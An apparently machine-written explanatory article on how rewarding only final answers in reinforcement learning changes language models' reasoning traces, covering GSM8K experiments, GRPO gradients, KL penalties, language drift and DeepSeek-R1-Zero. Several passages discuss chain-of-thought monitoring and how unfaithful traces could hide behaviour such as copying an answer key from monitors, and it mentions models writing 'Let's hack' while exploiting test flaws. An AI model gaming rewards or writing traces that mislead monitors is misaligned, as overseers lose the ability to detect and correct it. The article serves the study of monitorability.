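# How rewarding only final answers changes a model's written reasoning

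## Background: reasoning traces, outcome-only reward and Goodhart's law

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Often the reward depends only on the final answer, but training still changes the trace. This matters because developers and outside investigators read traces to find out what a model is doing, including whether it is misbehaving.

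### One problem, marked two ways

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The paper's model correctly calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12.

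The final answer, 12, matches the answer key, so an outcome-only reward gives it full marks. It would give the same marks to a clean derivation, a page of nonsense that ended in 12, or a bare 12 with no working. Process supervision scores the steps. A grader would pass the opening multiplication and fail the line about two days in a day. Under the labelling scheme that Uesato and colleagues used, everything after the first major mistake also counts as wrong. They picked this example because it was bad, so it shows that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning but is little evidence of how often that happens.

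### From answers to steps and back

To measure how often this happens, the same DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model in different ways. One version learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process supervision because the model learns to copy every step. The team trained another version using only final answers. The model produced 96 attempts at each problem, the team trained it on the attempts that ended in the right number, and they repeated the cycle. They then measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators.

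Final-answer error was almost the same, at 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for answer-only training, but trace error was 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for answer-only training. The trace figures are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators must object to a solution and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough. But the gap in trace error persisted when a learned scorer chose the best of the 96 attempts (4.4% against 12.4%). Answer-only training also needed far less human labelling, with one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution.

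However, a training signal based only on final answers need not be bad for the reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that scores solutions, using labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its outputs matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a network can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a similar effect. Its method rewards a model only for judging outcomes correctly, and the model also gets better at checking steps.

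The following year, the evidence moved in favour of marking steps. For the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to MATH, a much harder set of problems. They trained a process reward model on the labels and used it to pick one solution from many that a fixed generator had written. The chosen solutions were right on 78.2% of held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. In a smaller comparison, where the scorers trained on identical solutions and only the labels differed, step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to credit assignment. Step labels show where a mistake is, while a wrong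 final answer shows only that the solution contains one somewhere. That adds little information on hard problems, because nearly every attempt contains a mistake.

However, they did not train the generator with reinforcement learning. Their result concerns a scorer choosing among finished solutions, and it doesn't show what happens when a model trains against such a scorer for thousands of updates. For that kind of training, developers went back to rewarding final answers.

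*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as matching a number against the key:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

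Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is everything the model writes in reply, including the trace, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The Tulu team set $\alpha$ to 10. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, an earlier version of itself, with a strength set by $\beta$. The gains on GSM8K were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. When the team added a learned reward model's score to the reward from the check, GSM8K results got worse.

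Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much larger demonstration. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) it describes R1-Zero, a model trained from a raw base model with two rewards, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The tag reward depends on where the reasoning sits and ignores its content. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The released R1 went through further stages, some of which did score the trace, so R1-Zero is the cleaner specimen.)

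DeepSeek had tried process reward models and dropped them for three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a given step is correct is also hard, because automatic labelling is unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Finally, training a model against a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model learns to produce text that scores well without being good. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested, so the two findings do not conflict.

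The hacking objection has persisted. *VeriGate* (2026) repeats it for models optimised directly on step scores, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) responds by checking steps with a program instead of a learned judge. Meanwhile, RLVR has spread, and *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it simply as a popular way to improve reasoning.

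The check behind a "verifiable" reward can make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the check as a noisy channel with two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. Even a perfect check on answers would have accepted Tyrion's masks.

### What a reader can want from a trace

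Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. *Legibility* is how easily a human or another model can read and follow it. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what determined the answer. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell from the trace whether the model's behaviour has a given property. A monitor is a person or model that reads traces or actions to detect misbehaviour.

Suppose the answer key to the mask problem had slipped into the prompt, and a model copied the 12 from it but wrote "2 × 3 × 2 = 12" as its working. That trace is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor checking it for copying would find nothing. Another model might work the problem honestly in a shorthand of mixed English and Chinese, using every symbol to reach the answer. That trace is faithful but barely legible. A third model might copy the key, write "the key gives 12, use that", and then pad the trace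 with invented arithmetic. Most of that text is unfaithful, but the trace is monitorable for copying because the model states that it used the key. The same trace could still be useless for monitoring a different property, such as whether the model had recognised the problem as a test.

A trace's validity, meaning whether its steps are correct, is also separate from whether it records how the model reached its answer. "There are 2 days in a day" is false, but the model may well have got from 6 to 12 by multiplying by two, and the false step would then accurately record what it did. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and writing its output.

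Despite that caution, traces are worth reading for two reasons, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute.

One reason is that models must write out some of their reasoning. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Computation at a later token can use what earlier tokens produced at lower layers, but a result from a high layer can return to the lower layers only as written text. A calculation with more dependent steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues add an empirical premise, that models learn from so much human text that they tend to use the words of a trace roughly as people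 use them. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have left lines such as "Let's hack" in their traces. Korbak and colleagues think outcome-only reward helps here, because a trace that isn't scored can contain an intention that would be penalized in the model's visible output. When older models were prompted to think step by step, their reasoning was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their text.

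They acknowledge that the architectural argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, and the incriminating part could be elsewhere. The argument also covers only hard tasks, and they call it an open question whether the worst harms require hard reasoning. They think this is likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but less likely once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes actions that take little thought. Models' propensity to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to is weaker support still, because a model that knows someone is reading, or one trained under a penalty for length, may stop doing so. Nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

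Both conditions may also be fragile. New architectures could carry out long chains of reasoning internally, without words. Developers might score the trace directly, which has its own problems, or put pressure on it by accident, for instance by training the final output to look good when the same weights produce the trace. Models might also drift away from readable language as developers scale up outcome-based training. This last possibility is unusual because the architecture stays the same and developers score only results.

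### Goodhart's law and the thing nobody measures

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and harm is more likely when very large gaps are common enough.

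Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional. If the measure is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, then choosing the highest values of $M$ also chooses for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
- Extremal. Selection moves into a region where the old relation no longer holds. An instrument that under-reads winds above its design limit will mislead anyone who predicts storm damage from its readings in ordinary weather.
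- Causal. Acting on the measure, or on its causes, breaks its link with the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) the illustration is answer length: informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length does not make answers informative.
- Adversarial. Someone else, with other aims, exploits the measure. In the (possibly legendary) case from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

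In RLVR, the measure is the automatic check, and the goal is a model that really solves the problem. Goodhart's law applies directly, since a program, for example, can pass its unit tests and still not work.

R1-Zero's traces grew much longer over training, became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, although neither of its rewards was given for any of these changes. This differs from the cases above, where the measure that stops being informative is the one being optimized. An outcome-only reward optimizes the answer, and the only term in the RLVR formula that responds to the wording of the trace is the KL penalty, which pulls the wording back towards what it was. By this reasoning, a trace that no one scores should stay about as informative as it was before training, which is a large part of its appeal to monitors.

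## How a reward on the answer reshapes the reasoning before it

The reward depends only on the final answer, but the training update changes the probability of all the text the model wrote to reach it, most of which is usually the reasoning trace.

### The gradient for a trace and an answer

Call the trace $z$, a string of tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and let $y$ now stand for the answer alone. Given a question $x$, the model draws a trace with probability $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ and then an answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$. Its expected reward is

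$$J(\theta)=\sum_{z}\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,R(y).$$

The reward $R(y)$ has no $z$ in it. But training can raise $J$ only by changing the probabilities in front of $R(y)$, and one of them is the probability of the trace. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest) is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

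The model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of the trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Developers also subtract the average reward for the same question, $\bar R$, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction. The difference $A=R(y)-\bar R$ is called the advantage, and the trace's share of the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})\Big].$$

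The advantage has no subscript $t$, so the same number multiplies every token of the trace. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this for GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO estimates $\bar R$ by averaging the rewards of a group of sampled attempts at one question.

Suppose the model attempts the face-mask problem eight times and two attempts end in the correct answer, 12. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in the two correct attempts gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If one of the correct attempts contains "there are 2 days in a day", the update makes that line more likely, applying the same +0.75 to it as to the correct multiplication before it. If a wrong attempt begins with a correct step, the update makes that step less likely. In the version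 of GRPO that *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes, the advantage is also divided by the group's standard deviation, which changes the two values to about +1.73 and −0.58, but all tokens in an attempt still share one value.

When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. The reward therefore shapes the trace only through questions at the edge of the model's ability, which it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum.

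### Credit in one attempt and credit on average

In any single attempt, the uniform multiplier reinforces filler as strongly as the step that solved the problem, which Mishra and colleagues call a failure of credit assignment. Over many attempts, however, most of the undeserved credit cancels out.

Take one position in the trace, and let $s$ be the question plus everything written so far. Let $v(s)$ be the chance of reward at that point, and $q(s,a)$ the chance once the model has added token $a$. The expected update at that position is

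$$\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big[q(s,a)-v(s)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Terms that don't depend on the choice of $a$ drop out, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one and the gradient of that sum is zero. This leaves $q-v$, the amount by which the token changed the chance of success. If the model has a 60% chance of a right answer whether it writes "so" or "therefore", training favors neither word on average. If the line about two days in a day cuts the chance from 60% to 30%, training pushes its probability down, even though some attempts that contain it earn full reward.

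In effect the model runs a randomised experiment at every token. Given the text so far, chance alone decides which word comes next, so any lasting difference in reward between two words comes from what the words lead to. (The identity is exact for the plain policy gradient. Practical versions clip large steps and, like the objective in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), divide each attempt's contribution by its length, which distorts it somewhat.)

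Rewarding only the final answer does not in itself favour nonsense in the reasoning. The wording of the reasoning can still change because some wordings raise the chance of success, because training uses a finite number of samples, and because the same weights produce every token.

### Selection among ways of writing

The clearest demonstration of selection comes from *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025), which studied what reinforcement learning does to habits a model already has. This is hard to study in commercial models because their training data are secret, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on public mathematics texts mixed with three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in English. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning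 on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked which style the models used.

One style almost always became dominant, usually within the first pass through the training questions, and this shift coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. In one run with a 150-million-parameter model, 62% of solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style at the start of training and 28% were in the TinyGSM style. The TinyGSM style still became dominant, as it did in most runs at that size, where it was the more accurate of the two. The $q-v$ formula predicts this. The choice of format comes early in a solution and affects everything after it, so it receives credit even though the model was never rewarded for using a particular format.

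However, training does not always favour the style that starts out more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model's starting mix of styles barely changed and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, yet the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and ended with lower accuracy. A one-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary English, although that style was the rarest at the start and less accurate than the TinyGSM code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in English. If so, the outcome depends on how well a style does as training proceeds, and its initial accuracy is only a rough guide. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read traces, because selection on answers alone moved the larger model towards the most readable style available.

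This kind of selection works on what the base model already produces. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a common view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviour. Trained models beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a question, but the base models often catch up when each gets many, which suggests that they could already produce the successful solutions, with low probability. If a base model sometimes writes in clipped notes or switches language mid-calculation, training can amplify those habits too.

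Some strange-looking text may be useful to the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote traces with nonsensical phrases and random words, then returned to normal prose in their final responses. Cutting the traces off where they became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggests that the odd passages were not all junk, though the cut also removed any ordinary calculation that followed or was mixed in. *towards a typology of strange llm chains of thought* offers the guess that a run of filler might break a model out of a repetitive line of thought. If that were true, $q-v$ would be positive for the filler and training would keep it.

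### Drift where wording makes no difference

When two wordings are equally good, the update favors neither on average, but any single update often favors one. Suppose four of eight attempts at a question are correct, and four of the eight contain the word "Wait", which has no effect on success. The word appears in two correct and two incorrect attempts only 51% of the time. In the other 49%, it appears mostly in correct attempts, and the update makes it more likely, or mostly in incorrect attempts, and the update makes it less likely.

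*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits an attempt's advantage into one token's contribution and the contributions of all the others. In a long trace, the variance of the total far exceeds that of any single contribution, so the advantage applied to a filler word is mostly noise from the other tokens.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that the push on the token the model chose is roughly $A(1-\pi)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token chosen with 99% confidence is pushed by a hundredth of the advantage, and one chosen with 50% confidence by half of it. Choices of phrasing are often uncertain, so they are exposed to noise. The same factor makes losses hard to undo. Once one phrasing has close to 100% of the probability, the model stops sampling the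 alternatives and gets no data that could bring them back. Population geneticists call the equivalent process drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival can spread through a whole population or disappear from it by luck.

Zhao and colleagues' models at first wrapped the comment at the top of each program in a mixture of single and double quotation marks, then settled on one form over training. The choice doesn't affect what the program computes. Training may still have reinforced it because it appeared alongside something useful, since the models were also moving closer to the TinyGSM style in other ways at the time.

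If the model's answer doesn't depend on its trace at all, then $q=v$ for every token in the trace, and only noise or carry-over from elsewhere can change the wording. This may happen in practice, since Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that answer-only training can raise accuracy without making the answer rely on the trace.

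In theory, RLVR can move a model's output arbitrarily far from human language, because the trace can change without limit while the answers stay right. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reaches this result by modelling an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. It defines language drift as the expected KL divergence from human language to the model's output, where human language is a fixed but unknown distribution over traces and answers. Supervised training doesn't allow unlimited drift, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of texts, which are a fixed distance from human language. Sullivan and Koller stress that RLVR permits drift but does not by itself cause it.

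They also ran an experiment, training three small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on GSM8K, once by RLVR and once by imitating written solutions, with five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points, from nothing up to nine tenths of its length, and had three other small models guess the original model's answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. They scored a trace as more legible when these models guessed that answer more often.

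For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR traces were less legible than the imitation traces (the summed differences were −0.24 and −0.17), and the gap remained when the compared models were about equally accurate. For Qwen there was almost no difference (+0.02). Sullivan and Koller attribute this exception to what Qwen could already do. The base model often solved the problem but then kept writing further questions and answers until it reached the length limit, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and their language changed as they did so.

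They then replaced the readers with models from the other four seeds of the same method. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained by RLVR were worse at reading one another than the imitation runs were, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. Sampling noise would produce that, and so would selection if separate runs happened on different methods of working. The comparison also favours imitation, because all the imitation runs copied the same solutions. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the experiment used one set of easy problems, so the results are little guide to how much drift to expect in a large commercial model.

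Sampling settings also matter. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that when small R1-distilled models were trained on mathematics, several set-ups produced high accuracy but left nonsensical tokens in the traces. This happened especially at high sampling temperatures, which make a model choose unlikely words more often, so more of them turn up in its successful attempts.

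### Habits carried over in shared weights

The derivation so far treats each position in the trace as if training could adjust it separately. A network has one set of weights for all positions, and a step that makes one token more likely also changes the probability of others. To a first approximation, an update of size $\eta$ on an answer token $y$ changes the log-probability of a trace token $z_t$ by

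$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\cdot)\approx\eta A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\cdot)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\cdot).$$

The last product is large when the network represents the two contexts similarly. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) analyses such products and argues that language models' representations are similar enough for updates to raise the model's confidence systematically. This may be why its outputs become less varied after training.

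Habits a model learns for its answers can appear in its reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues warned of this accidental pressure, and researchers have since reported such carry-over in experiments.

The update is also coarse. Mishra and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with groups of two, four and eight attempts, and found that each gradient was concentrated in about two directions at every group size. They suggest that GRPO reinforces successful solutions as whole templates, without separating the parts that mattered. They did not test this, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' runs, in which whole formats rose and fell. Such changes can be abrupt. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a response style marked by the word "Wait" vanished between the 20th and 40th training steps, during a surge in the advantage.

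### Two styles, worked through

A small calculation shows how a modest benefit can replace one way of writing with another. Suppose a model writes 90% of its traces in plain English and succeeds on 60% of them. The other 10% are in clipped notes, and 65% of those succeed. Suppose also that each update multiplies a style's weight by $\exp(\text{reward})$, with the style's success rate as its reward. After $n$ updates the odds of clipped to plain are

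$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{e^{0.65n}}{e^{0.60n}}=\frac{e^{0.05n}}{9}.$$

The two styles become equally common when $e^{0.05n}=9$, after about 44 updates. After 100 updates, clipped notes make up 94% of the traces, and overall accuracy has risen from 60.5% to 64.7%. A developer watching only the accuracy curve would not see how much the traces had changed.

The calculation assumes two fixed styles with constant success rates, whereas a real model improves at whatever it practises. Its exponential rule is also faster than the plain policy gradient, which changes slowly when a style is seldom sampled. With a single adjustable log-odds and the same step size, the plain gradient would take about 266 updates to reach parity. The calculation also ignores sampling noise. In practice, 43% of groups of eight attempts would contain no clipped trace, and a developer would need about a thousand attempts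 before the five-point difference was as large as its standard error. Early in training, chance could easily eliminate the clipped style or spread it faster than its success rate warrants.

### What the KL penalty holds in place

The KL penalty from the Tulu formula works against all of these changes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the coefficient $\beta$ as setting how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

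For a single question, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Take expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and differentiate with respect to the probability of one reply. Setting the result to zero gives

$$R-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+1\Big)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^{*}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp(R/\beta).$$

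In the two-style example, training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ settles at odds of $e^{0.05/\beta}/9$. This is the formula for unpenalised training with $n$ replaced by $1/\beta$, so the final odds are the same as after $1/\beta$ unpenalised updates.

| KL strength $\beta$ | Equivalent free updates | Share of clipped traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 15% | 60.8% |
| 0.023 | 44 | 50% | 62.5% |
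| 0.01 | 100 | 94% | 64.7% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 65.0% |

Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters. A developer who gives 10 points for a right answer, as the Tulu team did, would need a $\beta$ ten times as large as with a 1-point reward to keep the same mix of styles.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, draws two consequences from the formula. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at a low $\beta$ such as 0.001 the best policy puts nearly all its probability on a single solution. Second, two replies with *equal* reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect because rare correct solutions stay rare. For people who read traces it is reassuring, because the mix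 of readable and unreadable replies among the correct ones should stay as it was.

The table seems to contradict this because it describes a model that can choose its style but can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. If the formula applies instead to complete replies, each with a reward of 1 or 0, the best policy at a small $\beta$ keeps the correct replies in their old proportions and drops the rest. Clipped traces would then make up 6.5 in 60.5, or just under 11%, and the model would answer every question correctly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real models often can't reach this ideal, and that a small $\beta$ then favors whichever policy has the higher success rate, however far it is from the base model. Real training falls between the table and this ideal, closer to the table when the questions are hard.

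The penalty can also be much smaller for a shift between existing styles than for a new way of writing. The reference model already writes clipped notes a tenth of the time, so a model that switched to them entirely would have a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, however long the traces are. At $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is 0.023, less than the gain in accuracy of 0.045. A private shorthand that departs from the reference by 0.1 per token over a 1,000-token trace would have a divergence of 100, and at $\beta=0.01$ the penalty would equal the whole reward for a right answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a related result, that the penalty for a systematic change across the reasoning grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. A KL penalty is therefore better at preventing a new language than at preventing a shift towards the least readable habits that the base model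 already had.

Zhao and colleagues tested this effect by varying the penalty's coefficient. At 0.001, the favoured style replaced all others. At 0.01, some solutions were still in ordinary English, and final accuracy was about the same. Accuracy was also similar without the penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has little reason to keep the penalty.

Recent research recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, call KL regularisation "ubiquitous" and build their method around it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the penalty on the reasoning but removes it from the answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, from July 2026, has no KL term in its GRPO objective. These academic recipes are weak evidence of how large AI companies train their models.

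Even with the penalty, the wording may change a lot over training. Zhang and colleagues update the reference model periodically, so the penalty applies only to changes since the last update. In the two-style example with $\beta=0.1$, each round of training multiplies the odds of clipped notes by 1.65. If the developer resets the reference after each round, ten rounds multiply the odds by 148, and the share of clipped notes ends at 94%, the same as with a fixed reference and $\beta=0.01$.

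Sullivan and Koller offer a proof that limiting how far a model's language drifts must reduce its accuracy, because loosening any such limit allows a higher expected reward. They connect this with DeepSeek's finding that rewarding consistent language made R1's traces more readable but lowered its performance. The theorem shows less than it seems to, because their measure of drift becomes large whenever the model stops producing something that people do produce, including wrong answers. A model that wrote only clear, correct English would count as having drifted a long way, since it would almost never make a human mistake. Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that on problems people can't solve, a right answer after a human-like wrong trace would mean that the words of the trace had changed their meaning. But a model could also write a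 correct trace in ordinary words that no person had thought to put together. They have not yet tested the theorem by experiment, and how much accuracy a model would lose for a given degree of readability remains an empirical question.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

In text written by people, clear working and correct answers plausibly go together, because a careful author tends to produce both. A model trained on that text learns the association. As Korbak and colleagues note, almost all the training pressure on earlier models came from data that people had written or judged, and outcome-based reinforcement learning does not tie the reasoning to such data. Selecting only for correct answers could therefore break the association, aKind of failure that people who worry about unreadable traces often explain with Goodhart's law.

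The causal variant fits best. If care produces both clarity and correctness, then raising correctness by some other means will not produce clarity.

The extremal variant applies in some cases. An association learned from human text may hold while the model's solutions resemble human ones, then fail once training leads to different solutions. Sullivan and Koller's results fit this pattern, since legibility suffered in the two models that had to find new behaviour and held up in the one that did not. *Embedded Agency* warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Legible traces early in a training run would then be poor evidence that later ones will be legible.

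Regressional Goodhart instead describes a loss of validity in the steps. A correct answer reflects both sound reasoning and luck, so selecting for correct answers also selects for some luck, as with the faulty solution to the mask problem. The adversarial variant would apply if the reward depended on the trace, but it does not fit a pure outcome reward, because a model gains nothing by misleading a reader whose opinion doesn't affect the score.

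*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) provides a rare measurement of the link between reasoning and answer weakening. In this image recognition study, a model reasons about which object a request refers to, names its category and draws a box around it. Training rewarded only the position of the box. After 500 steps, the share of correct boxes had risen by 1.4 percentage points, but the share of those correct boxes for which the model named the wrong category had also risen, from 6.5% to 7.9%. Across 10,000 test images, 229 showed this mismatch only after training and 132 only before, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The effect was small, but it also appeared in a model that had first been trained on written reasoning.

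Still, calling this Goodhart's law is misleading in one respect. As R1-Zero's traces already suggested, the answer check remains as good a measure as ever, but the reasoning becomes harder to read, which hurts the monitors who relied on its readability. The usual remedy for Goodhart's law, a better measure of the goal, would not help, because even a flawless answer key would leave all the arithmetic in this section unchanged.

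Relaxed selection in biology is a closer parallel. Fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations because sight no longer affects whether they survive. But the parallel applies only to wording that doesn't affect the answer. When wording does affect it, training on answers pushes the trace towards whatever form helps the model answer correctly. That can be the readable form, as when Zhao and colleagues' larger models switched from code to English.

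## Length, language and readability

DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero is the most detailed public account of how answer-only training changes a large model's reasoning traces. It describes one model from early 2025. Later models have different quirks, and researchers disagree about how many of those quirks come from rewarding only answers.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a deliberately simple training set-up. The prompt instructed the model to reason before answering but gave no advice on how to reason. The rewards for correct results and correctly placed tags had equal weight. Training lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

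The traces grew steadily over training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer receives no accuracy reward, so the old limit probably penalized very long traces.

The wording also changed during training. DeepSeek counted ten words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. The traces were also much longer by then, so reflection may not have taken up a larger share of the text. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek raised the length limit. In one trace, the model interrupts its work on an algebra problem to write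 "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then starts again from the original equation.

Accuracy rose over the same period. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH problem set it went from about 55% to 90%, while the easy levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there. (Some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give R1-Zero's score on the AIME competition as 71.0%, where the revised paper has 77.9%.)

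DeepSeek suspects that some of these hard-to-read traces mix English and Chinese because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage switching languages, and the KL penalty was weak because its coefficient was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

### Why the traces grew

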